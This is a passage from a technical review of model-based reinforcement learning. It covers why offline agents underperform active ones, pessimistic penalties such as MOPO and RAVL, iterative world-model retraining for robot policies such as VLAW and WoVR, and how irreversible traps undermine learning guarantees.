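Very small differences can start this process in an offline agent. In one test, tandem agents were given the active agent's starting weights, mixed with a small share of random ones. Even a slight change eventually led to a large difference in score, although the test used only one random seed. Starting passive agents from the active agent's exact weights made no clear difference, because they train on the data in a different order anyway and their policies soon diverge.

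On a version of Space Invaders, the passive agent solved the task and learned faster than the active one. On the robot-arm and four-legged running tasks, passive agents also improved faster at first, presumably because they had successful runs to learn from, but then their scores became unstable or dropped.

On some tasks with numerical inputs, the passive agent's prediction errors rose in the second half of training. This suggests that the model was overfitting a fixed dataset, which is a different problem from a planner exploiting the model's errors. New data would help with both, so a lower score for the passive agent doesn't by itself show which problem caused it.

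Each of the main results averages only three random seeds, so the result for any one task is uncertain, and the pattern across all 31 tasks is much stronger evidence. In an early test on the robot-arm task, the passive agent had a low score but accurate values, which contradicted the explanation. The contradiction disappeared in a repeat with three seeds.

### The same model does not always rescue the second agent

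To test whether the offline agents failed only because they had learned worse models, Chen and colleagues gave tandem agents an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step, so that only the policy and value estimates could differ. This almost closed the gap on a hopping task, but a large gap remained on a task with a four-legged robot. Passive agents that trained with a fixed copy of the active agent's final model also fell short.

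The researchers conclude that the model and the policy both contribute. The test rules out a worse model as the only cause, but model errors could still cause much of the remaining gap. In the telescoped sum, the difference between a policy's predicted and true value depends on the model's errors in the states that policy visits. The active agent had corrected the model along its own paths, so the same model could be accurate for the active agent's policy and badly wrong for the tandem agent's.

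A perfect model removes this ambiguity. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) took offline agents that train on short imagined runs and replaced their learned models with the true simulator. On a scale where expert performance is about 100, scores fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one hopping dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one walking dataset, although the change should have raised them. Scores on two of the three datasets for a running robot hardly changed.

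The cause is a value that the agent uses but never updates. Suppose every imagined run starts in a recorded state and lasts ten steps. Some states may be reachable only on the tenth step. The agent uses the estimated value of such a state to update the value of the state before it, but no imagined run continues past the tenth step, so the agent never updates the estimate itself. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states. In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues solved the problem by supplying the correct values for 0.4% of the states that came up in training.

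BorderWorld had a similar problem with squares that the agent could never enter. Here the states are real and the model is perfect, but the values are still wrong. Sims and colleagues believe that the agents' usual penalty for model uncertainty had been hiding the problem by accident. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappeared.

An agent that acts can therefore discover errors in its value estimates as well as in its model. DreamerV3 also learns values from imagined runs of limited length, so untested value estimates may explain some of its offline failures. The experiments with the shared model can't distinguish this possible cause from exploitation of the model.

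Data from the agent's own plans don't always solve the problem, either. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that starts with random actions and adjusts them step by step, following the slope of the model's predictions. It found plans that worked in the model but failed in the simulator. The researchers ran those plans in the simulator and retrained the model on the outcomes, as self-correction requires, but the planner didn't improve.

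Retraining the model on its original data did help when the data was slightly distorted in ways chosen to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. This smoothed the predictions, so their slope guided the planner better. Even without this retraining, a planner that compared many sampled plans had shown almost no gap between model and simulator. The problem therefore came partly from how the first planner searched, which more accurate data about its past plans didn't change.

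### How much of its own data an agent needs

In the Atari tandem experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the second network partly on its own games. The gap shrank substantially when those games made up 10% to 20% of its training data, and disappeared when they made up half.

Chen and colleagues let their passive agents add 2,000 steps of their own experience at regular intervals. The added steps equaled 1%, 10% or 50% of the original data, depending on the interval. With 10%, the passive agents largely recovered the active agent's performance, and their prediction errors fell.

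When 1% of the data came from the agents themselves, some agents' scores fluctuated a lot, and a few agents did worse than those with no data of their own. The researchers suggest that scores rose after each addition of new runs and then fell as the model overfitted again. The new runs may also have acted as noise, because they were unlike the rest of the data and too rare for the model to learn from properly.

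A fixed schedule collects data whether or not the agent needs them. The researchers therefore tested an adaptive version that runs the current policy for four test episodes every 5,000 steps and computes

novelty ratio = world-model loss on the test runs / world-model loss on stored runs

If the ratio is above 1.35, the agent collects 2,000 steps and adds them to its data. This agent did about as well as the agent on the 10% schedule but added only 5.67% on average, or roughly one collection for every seven checks. The amount ranged from nothing on two tasks to 20.31% on a task where a robot arm had to reach a small target using camera images.

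The figure of 5.67% leaves out the test episodes. A full training run has 200 checks, which take 800 test episodes in total. In the maze, where an episode lasts 500 steps, the agent takes 400,000 real steps only to decide whether to collect more data. If real actions are expensive or dangerous, the saving is much smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs these episodes, though they suggest that fewer checks might be enough.

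The ratio can also miss failures. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, a collision sends the player back to the start. An agent that plays badly therefore spends most of its time in familiar states, and the model's average error stays low. This may be why the adaptive agent added no data of its own on that task.

For some agents, even 10% is not enough. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on 55 Atari games. One agent played 90% of the episodes and the other played 10%, and both trained on the same batches of their combined data. The agent that played less still did significantly worse. These agents had no world model and learned from scratch. The passive DreamerV3 agents may have needed less correction because they had a finished dataset with many successful runs.

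### Can broad data replace feedback?

The two agents in a tandem experiment have the same data, but they differ in how well those data cover the states their own policies visit. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, this is the mismatch c_learned, which an agent keeps small by acting and retraining. A sufficiently broad dataset could keep c_learned small for many policies, and then an agent might not need to act.

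The opposite extreme is a dataset that contains only successful behaviour. Chen and colleagues split the active agent's data at the halfway point and treated the second half, when the agent was mostly successful, as expert data. Passive agents trained on this half did worse than those trained on all the data, and also worse than those trained on a random sample of the same size drawn from the whole training period. The expert half's lack of variety therefore hurt performance, not just its smaller size.

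The maze was a partial exception, because late in training the first half alone worked better than the random sample. The active agent had solved the maze by the halfway point and mostly repeated the same routes afterwards, so including those runs made the data less varied.

The researchers then collected broad data instead, using Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for reaching states where the models in an ensemble disagree. The tandem agents now performed about as well as the active agents that had collected the data, and the passive agents generally did better. This is weaker evidence than it seems that broad data removes the need for feedback, because each active agent used one policy to explore and trained another for the task, and the task policy never collected data either. Chen and colleagues recognise this, though they think the task policy may still have gained something from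 sharing a model with the policy that explored.

An active agent that pursued the task itself is a fairer comparison for the passive agents. Passive agents with exploration data matched it on some tasks but scored much lower on the robot-arm and four-legged running tasks, probably because most of the data had little to do with those tasks.

Collecting data with a mixture of task reward and exploration reward helped on these harder tasks. The best mixture was half exploration reward for the four-legged robot, and 90% for the maze and the robot arm.

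Earlier experiments without a world model gave similar results. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let agents explore for a million steps without any task reward, then added rewards to the data and trained new agents on it. TD3, a standard online algorithm, usually did better on this data than three algorithms designed for offline learning. On four tasks with a simulated walker, agents trained on exploration data scored on average 106% higher than agents trained on data from an agent that had been learning to stand.

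Even then, performance on a running task stayed well below that of the best policy. Broad coverage helps only if it includes states relevant to the task. With a robot arm, random movement produced better data than all eight exploration methods, which had pushed the arm into positions that were no use for the task.

Lin and colleagues have some evidence that more varied data can partly make up for a lack of feedback. They also trained groups of ten agents, with each agent playing 10% of the episodes. Each member had the same share of its own data as the weaker agent in the 90/10 pair, but the rest came from nine other agents instead of one. The group members scored higher, even though their training data probably matched their own policies less well. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage was responsible but leave a rigorous test to future work.

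*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found a similar result with robot policies. It compared two training sets for a world model, both containing the same 200 expert demonstrations. One added 1,000 runs from an early version of a policy, whose behaviour was more varied, and the other added 1,000 runs from the final version. On both tasks, the model trained on the more varied runs predicted better at every horizon. However, the test episodes came from many versions of the policy, which favours a model trained on broad data, and better predictions don't guarantee better control.

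An agent can also succeed at a hard task with no feedback at all. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft purely from recorded experience. Dreamer 4 trained its policy inside a world model and outperformed agents that only copied the recorded behaviour. So even if Ostrovski and colleagues are right about instability, that instability doesn't always prevent success.

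But more data of the same kind may not be enough. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved this for imitation learning, where a learner tries to match an expert, in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* An offline learner sees only recordings of the expert, while an interactive learner can also ask what the expert would do in states the learner reaches itself. Suppose the learner's networks can represent how good each action is for the expert, but can't necessarily represent the expert's policy. The interactive learner can then succeed with a number of questions that doesn't depend on the number of states. Without further assumptions, no offline method can avoid needing an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the possible expert policies, and some popular offline methods can fail even with infinite data.

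This happens because such a learner looks for actions as good as the expert's instead of copying the expert's route, and those actions can lead to states that never appear in the recordings. The theorem concerns advice from an expert, not observed rewards, but the second network had the same difficulty on Atari.

The passive agent seems to do worse mostly because it lacks data about the states its own policy visits. Broad data can supply what is missing, but the exploring agents collected it for a million steps and still missed much of what the harder tasks required. An agent that acts collects data from the states its current policy visits, and it can keep doing so as the policy changes. This is why *Rollback* (2026), a method for training robot policies, keeps updating its world model with real outcomes instead of relying on the expert data it started with.

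## What replaces correction when new data are absent or rare

An offline agent never finds out that a plan is overrated, and more planning makes its choices worse. Suppose its dataset covers one plan well, so the model correctly predicts a return of 60 for it. Many unfamiliar plans each have a true return of 50, and the model's errors in predicting their returns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. A planner that compares the known plan with three unfamiliar ones picks the known plan 60% of the time. With ten unfamiliar plans it picks the known plan 18% of the time, and with a hundred it almost never does.

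An online agent would start with the same mistakes. Of a hundred unfamiliar plans, about 16 would have predictions above 60. The agent would try those one after another, get 50 each time, and then return to the known plan permanently. The offline agent settles on the plan with the most inflated prediction and keeps it, because nothing in its dataset contradicts the model.

### Reversing the sign of the bonus

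The usual remedy is pessimism, which many researchers call conservatism. Where SOMBRL adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the reward, the method in *MOPO* (2020) subtracts one:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest penalised return.

MOReL, which Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues also published in 2020, instead sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. In its model, every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where the reward is very low. This is the opposite of R-max, which assigns the highest reward to unknown pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says such methods are meant to keep the model from predicting spurious high-reward transitions in unknown regions.

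The argument for the penalty mirrors the one for SOMBRL's bonus. If λu(s, a) is at least as large as the model's error at every step, the penalties along an imagined run add up to at least the gap between the policy's predicted and true value. Write U(π) for the expected discounted sum of u along an imagined run of policy π. The penalised prediction m(π) − λU(π) is then never higher than the true value v(π). For the policy π̂ that the planner chooses, and any other policy π, it follows that

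v(π̂) ≥ m(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ m(π) − λU(π) ≥ v(π) − 2λU(π)

The first step is the lower bound. The second holds because the planner picks the policy with the highest penalised prediction, and the third because the model underestimates the return of π by at most λU(π). So the agent's return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that policy's penalty. This guarantee is strong only when the other policy stays where the model is reliable.

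Pessimism keeps the predicted value of the chosen policy no higher than its true value, so any regret stays in the hidden shortfall rather than showing up as a visible gap, as it would under optimism. This suits an agent that couldn't learn from a visible gap.

In the route example, the predicted returns are 5 for the road, 9 for the bridge and 4 for the tunnel, and the true returns are 5, 2 and 8. Without a penalty, an offline agent with data only on the road takes the bridge on every trip and gets 6 less each time than it would from the tunnel. A penalty of 8 on each unfamiliar route changes the predictions to 5, 1 and −4, so the agent takes the road and gets 3 less than it would from the tunnel. The greedy online agent also settles on the road, after one bad trip, and neither agent ever tries the tunnel. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes pessimism as optimism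 inverted, notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value is high.

### If the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The lower bound holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the true error, and nobody can check that without new data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that in practice MOPO relies on rules of thumb based on an ensemble of networks. MOPO's original experiments used the largest noise predicted by any network in the ensemble as the penalty, which partly measures randomness in the environment rather than epistemic uncertainty. Later versions typically use the disagreement between the networks.

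A disagreement penalty can fail too, because networks trained on the same data may share a mistake. If they all predict about 9 for the bridge and the penalty is 1, the penalised prediction is 8 and the agent takes the bridge on every trip. The planner also tends to find such cases, since it searches for plans with high predicted reward after the penalty. A larger λ gives more protection but rules out more good plans.

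*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty, based on epistemic uncertainty, to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

### A penalty that works for another reason

Sims and colleagues call the failure they found with a perfect simulator the edge-of-reach problem, after the states at the very end of imagined runs, whose values the agent never updates. Further measurements suggest that this problem, rather than model exploitation, causes most of the trouble on the standard benchmark. Without a penalty, the estimated values grew exponentially during training. False rewards could explain this growth only if the model predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

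Uncertainty penalties help with this because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the model also tends to be uncertain. Sims and colleagues found that the usual penalties correlated with disagreement about the values.

Their own method, RAVL, is pessimistic about values instead of the model. It trains several value networks and updates each one towards the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

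Q(s, a) ← r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The networks' estimates differ most for states whose values are never updated, so taking the minimum mostly lowers the estimates for those states. With the perfect simulator, RAVL scored 107.2 and 103.5 on the hopping and walking datasets where the earlier method had scored below 10. With learned models, RAVL roughly matched the best methods that penalise model uncertainty, but the learned models for these tasks are very accurate. Sims and colleagues expect that other environments may need both kinds of pessimism.

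### Whether offline agents need pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent without any penalty. The first test is a choice between two slot-machine arms, repeated 100 times. The dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. An ensemble trained on this data disagrees roughly ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the first arm.

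Their alternative gives the policy a memory and trains it on many plausible models. The second arm is better in some of these models and worse in others, so the policy learns to try the unfamiliar arm briefly and then keep whichever arm gives more reward. If it tries the second arm ten times and that arm gives a reward only 10% of the time, it loses about 4 points. If the arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the pessimistic agent misses 40 points, while the agent that experiments misses almost none.

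This agent trains on a fixed dataset and learns from new data only once it is in use, when its policy responds to what happens during each test episode. The approach therefore needs an environment in which a short trial does no lasting harm.

For robot tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which uses 100 networks as its plausible models and picks one for each imagined run. It stops a run only when the model's uncertainty exceeds the highest level in the dataset, so runs often last for hundreds of steps. Most model-based agents keep their runs short to limit the build-up of errors. Long runs have an advantage, however, because the agent estimates a value as

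the imagined rewards over H steps + γᴴ × the estimated value of the last state

With γ = 0.99, the estimated value is weighted by 0.90 after ten steps and by 0.08 after 256, so an inflated value at the end of a long rollout has little effect. When the researchers stopped rollouts earlier, at an uncertainty level that 10% of the dataset exceeds, the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agents severely overestimated their values.

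NEUBAY's results across all 33 datasets varied with data quality and coverage. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On the 12 walking and running datasets, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On a set of maze tasks, it scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that used a model.

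Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed the average on those 12 datasets, and a large one reduced it to 57.4. But the effect varied widely between datasets, and on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers found this by running the policies in the true environment. They also used such runs to tune two settings for each dataset, as is common in this field. A designer with only a dataset couldn't run these tests, and so wouldn't know whether it needed a penalty.

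Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also present a method without an uncertainty penalty, PSPO, and report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. PSPO draws models from an ensemble, giving more weight to those whose predictions fit the agent's current value estimates. It is still cautious, since it penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy and limits the size of each update. The weighting adds no new observations. If a value estimate is too high, a model that shares the error may fit it better than an accurate model.

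### Asking people which imagined run looks real

People can often see that a prediction is wrong without testing it in the real environment, for example when an imagined robot passes through a wall. *RENEW*, published in July 2026, uses such judgements to repair the model itself. A person looks at two short imagined runs and picks the more realistic one. The method then adjusts the model to give the preferred run a higher probability.

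For a run σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each transition. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers run A to run B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Suppose A does not pass through the wall and has ℓ = −5, while B does and has ℓ = −2. The formula gives A a 5% chance of being preferred. When the person picks A, training makes A's transitions more probable and B's less probable.

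People comparing two imagined runs have to be asked which is more realistic. In an example from the paper, one run reaches the goal of a maze in three steps by cutting through a wall, and the other takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which run does the task better may choose the first, and a method that learned from that answer would reinforce the exploit.

A choice between two runs contains much less information than an observed transition. In tests on small puzzles and mazes, a model trained from scratch on such choices needed about a million of them to roughly match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 real transitions. At five seconds per choice, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to make them. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and concentrates on the places where an ensemble's predictions differ.

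In mazes of four sizes, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 84–88% to 94–97% with 1,600 labels, which would take a little over two hours at the same pace. The same number of labels spread evenly raised it to 90–93%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

These labels came from a program that compared each imagined transition with the true one. Human labelers will make mistakes, and they can spot an agent walking through a wall more easily than a slightly wrong speed. The tests also measured the model's accuracy, not the return of a policy planned with it. A maze model that gets 5% of its transitions wrong may still contain a false shortcut, and one may be enough to mislead a planner.

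RENEW also selects its queries differently from an agent that corrects itself by acting. It takes random actions from states where the ensemble's predictions disagree, rather than searching for plans with a high predicted return. A person may therefore never see an error that all the networks share, even if the planner relies on it.

### One round of VLAW

Developers of robot policies can usually run some real trials, though each needs a person to reset the scene and watch the robot. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They can practise inside a video world model, which generates the images the robot's cameras would record after each movement. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent trend towards improving such a model and the policy together. *World Models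 for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous grounding in real experience among the practical requirements for world models.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, tested this on a robot arm with five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. They first trained the policy on 25 demonstrations per task. One round then goes as follows:

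1. The robot attempts each kind of task 50 times, and a person records whether each attempt succeeds.
2. The researchers retrain the video model on these attempts, along with its original data. In the first round, they also retrain a second model, which judges from a video whether the task was completed.
3. The policy makes 500 attempts at each kind of task inside the video model. The judge keeps an attempt only if it gives success a probability above 80%.
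4. The researchers train the policy to imitate its successful attempts, both real and imagined.

The average success rate rose from 46.0% to 74.4% after one round and 86.8% after two. A comparison policy that had as many real attempts but imitated only the real successes reached 64.8% and then 75.2%. So about two-thirds of the first round's gain came from imitating real successes, and the rest came from using the video model.

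The real failures made the imagined attempts much more useful. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded movements in the video model and compared the outcomes with the real ones on 50 clips in which the robot touched an object. A model trained on expert demonstrations, which contain few failures, showed success in 11 of the 20 clips where the robot had failed. After training on the policy's own attempts, the model showed success in only one of those clips. It also slightly underestimated success, missing 4 of the 30 real successes instead of 2.

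The original policy failed 54% of the time. If the error rates on the clips also held for its imagined attempts, roughly four in ten imagined successes would be false in the expert-trained model, compared with one in sixteen in the retrained model. Without retraining, the policy would have learned to imitate many movements that don't work.

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the same bias towards success in other video models, particularly when the robot only just missed. They trained their model on successes and near misses, and retrained it on new attempts after improving the policy. On two tasks with a real robot arm, the first round of training in imagination raised the success rate by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points. A second round brought the total gains to 36.7 and 26.6 points. The model correctly predicted success or failure 87% of the time, so the policy still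 had errors to exploit.

### One round of WoVR

In VLAW, the policy imitates a fixed set of imagined successes. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy by reinforcement learning in the model, which gives it many more chances to find the model's errors. In each of many rounds, the policy makes a group of imagined attempts and then becomes more likely to take the actions from those that scored above the group's average.

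The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, so the "real" attempts took place in a conventional simulator. For each group of ten tasks, the policy first made 1,500 attempts, and the researchers trained a video model on them. The policy then practised in this model. Some imagined attempts started near the point where the policy usually fails, so that the model had fewer steps in which to make errors. The improved policy then made 1,000 new attempts, the researchers retrained the model on these, and practice continued.

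The average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5% when training started from one demonstration per task. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 2,500 attempts and no world model reached 44.6%. The full method also raised the average on physical robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one, with 30 trials per task.

A further test on two of the LIBERO groups separates the value of newer data from the value of more data:

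| Attempts used to train the video model | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, then 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand more attempts by the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the new policy added 6.7. This difference fits the results of the passive and tandem experiments.

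Enough data from elsewhere may reduce the need for real trials. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) used a video model with broad earlier training and only ten demonstrations from the target tasks. Policies trained in this model succeeded 57.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for reinforcement learning on about 2,500 episodes in the actual simulator. Policies improved further when the researchers also trained the video model on target-task episodes.

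### Discounting suspected hallucinations

Robotics researchers call a video model's false predictions hallucinations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to detect them instead of correcting them. They replay recorded movements in the video model, compare the resulting images with the real ones, and train a separate network to predict how unreliable a generated clip is. The network gives each clip a score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives the reward

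R̂ = (1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a success in a clip with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

HaWMPO's discount resembles MOPO's penalty, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the true return. MOPO subtracts its penalty, which can make a suspicious success worth less than a failure. HaWMPO multiplies the reward instead, so a success is never worth less than a failure. With α = 0.3, even a success with the highest possible H earns 0.7, while a failure earns 0. HaWMPO also subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the only success among eight imagined attempts is a hallucination, the discount therefore cancels out, and the policy learns from the hallucination as strongly as it would without the discount.

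On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR reached 60.9% in the same test, but without its second round of data, because the researchers trained every world model only once. The comparison therefore shows what a discount adds to a fixed model, but not whether a discount can replace retraining. The original WoVR experiments can't answer that question either. On one group of tasks, WoVR without the second round scored 76.2% in those experiments but only 49.6% in the HaWMPO comparison, so other differences between the set-ups must have a large effect.

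HaWMPO raised the average success rate on two real-robot tasks from 67.5% to 80.0%, compared with 72.5% for WoVR. Each method had 40 trials, so HaWMPO's lead over WoVR is three successes.

A moderate penalty strength (α = 0.3) worked best on two groups of tasks, and the maximum (α = 1) worked best on the third, where hallucinations built up more. The researchers explain that too strong a penalty discards imagined experience that is useful despite its flaws, so pessimism again leads to missed opportunities.

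### How far exploitation runs between real trials

An agent that practises in a fixed model is in the offline setting until its next real trial. Jiang and colleagues plotted the success rate in imagination alongside the rate in the actual simulator. Before they retrained the model, the imagined rate could keep rising while the simulator rate lagged behind. After retraining, the two rates agreed more closely.

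A simple calculation shows how the interval matters. Suppose each update to the policy raises its predicted return by 2, and that k updates after the last retraining, the model overestimates the policy by 0.1k². The error grows with the square because the policy visits unfamiliar states more often and also moves further from the data. The true gain since the last retraining is then

2k − 0.1k²

It peaks at 10 after ten updates and is back to zero after twenty, by which time the predicted gain is 40. Suppose also that each retraining removes the current overestimate, and that the policy gets twenty updates in total:

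| Updates between retrainings | Predicted gain per interval | True gain after twenty updates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 |

In this example, retraining once halfway through raises the gain from zero to 20, and each additional retraining adds less. That may be why WoVR and VLAW gained so much from only one or two rounds. The numbers depend on how quickly the error grows. Starting imagined runs near the point of failure, as WoVR does, or penalising uncertain predictions should slow that growth, so the policy can practise for longer between trials.

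VLAW limits exploitation differently, by having its policy generate 500 imagined attempts per task and learn only from those the judge keeps. The policy can therefore pick up an error only if its existing behaviour encounters it. In WoVR, the policy can find an error and exploit it further with each update.

A developer can't use the imagined success rate to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising while the policy exploits the model. Only real attempts by the current policy show the gap between imagined and real success, so even deciding when to retrain requires some real trials.

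## Irreversible actions: learning the truth too late

Retraining corrects an agent's model, but it doesn't undo the actions that produced the data. Suppose a delivery robot's learned model predicts a return of 5 for the road and 9 for a shortcut down a steep bank. The robot takes the shortcut and slides into a ditch that it can't climb out of. Retraining on this one trip closes the gap between predicted and observed returns, because the model now correctly predicts that the bank leads to the ditch and that every action there returns 0. The robot is still stuck, so it earns no further reward.

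The ditch is a trap, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as a state that makes regret grow at least in proportion to time once the agent reaches it. An ordinary mistake, like the bad trip over the bridge, adds a fixed amount of regret, which matters less as good trips follow. But the robot in the ditch loses another 5 for every trip it can no longer make.

### How guarantees leave traps out

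Most proofs that an agent learns well exclude this outcome by assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe three common ways of doing so:

- Someone resets the agent. In Curi and colleagues' tests, the pendulum hung down again at the start of every 400-step episode, so even the worst plan could spoil only one episode.
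- The agent can get from every state to every other. Researchers often call such environments ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, paraphrase the condition as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before they had explored much.
- Regret counts only what the agent could still achieve from its current state. By this measure, the robot in the ditch has a regret of 0, because no policy does better there.

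Strehl and colleagues use the last of these when they count bad steps. So does asymptotic optimality, a common goal that requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

These assumptions are reasonable for a simulator, which a researcher can restart at will, but much less so for a spacecraft or a surgical robot. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop trying random actions.

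### Heaven or Hell

Without such an assumption, no agent can guarantee good results by trial and error alone. Plaut and colleagues show this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

Giving the agent a safe choice doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a known option gives a reward of 1/2 per step, while an untried option takes the agent permanently to a state that gives 1 per step in one possible world and 0 in the other. The agent has T steps. Let N be the number of steps it spends on the known option before it tries the untried one, with N = T if it never does.

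- In the good world, the best possible total is T. The agent gets N/2 + (T − N), so its regret is N/2.
- In the bad world, the best possible total is T/2. The agent gets N/2, so its regret is (T − N)/2.

The two regrets add up to T/2, whatever N is. Until the agent tries the new option, it receives 1/2 at every step in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in. Any strategy, even a random one, therefore gives N the same probability distribution in both worlds. The two expected regrets then also add up to T/2, so at least one is T/4 or more.

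Over 1,000 steps, an agent that never tries the option loses 500 in the good world, and one that tries it immediately loses 500 in the bad world. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to try it has an expected loss of 250 in each world, and no strategy can do better in both.

Learning is as easy as possible in this problem because one observation corrects the model completely. If the agent could then go back, it would lose only half a point by testing the option in the bad world.

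Prior knowledge can help. If an agent has good reason to believe that the option leads to the good state with probability 0.6, it can expect 600 points from taking the option, compared with 500 from staying. Taking the option still carries a 40% chance of getting nothing, and the agent can't learn the probability by trying it.

Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result about agents that are guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. Suppose such an agent has tried some plan a hundred times without success. In one of these environments, everything so far would have looked the same, but the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must keep trying every plan, no matter how many times it has failed.

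If one of those things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will eventually be destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it permanently loses access to actions that could destroy it. Their proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever.

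A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, may sensibly stop exploring instead. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 after it, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If it still pays nothing at step 100, the probability that it never will rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the agent stops trying it, although the second action may eventually pay more.

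### Why chasing overestimates raises the danger

A planner that searches for the highest prediction makes traps more dangerous, because it tests overrated plans one after another. The agent in the earlier example had one familiar plan worth 60 and a hundred unfamiliar plans worth 50 each, and its predictions had a standard deviation of 10. About 16 of the unfamiliar plans will have predictions above 60, and the agent loses about 160 points in total by testing them.

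Suppose that five of the hundred plans are traps. Nothing in the agent's data distinguishes them, so the model predicts about 50 for them too. Each trap has a 16% chance of a prediction above 60, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%. The agent keeps testing plans until none has a prediction above 60, so it also has a 58% chance of entering a trap. An agent that tried a single unfamiliar plan at random would have a 5% chance.

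Deliberate optimism makes this worse. If the agent adds two standard deviations to every unfamiliar prediction, it is almost certain to enter a trap. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes.

If the model undervalues a trap, on the other hand, the error goes uncorrected but does no harm.

### Staying where return is possible

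One response is to explore only states from which the agent can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if, no matter when someone stops the exploration, the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. A novice flying a model helicopter does something similar by staying low enough to land safely at any moment.

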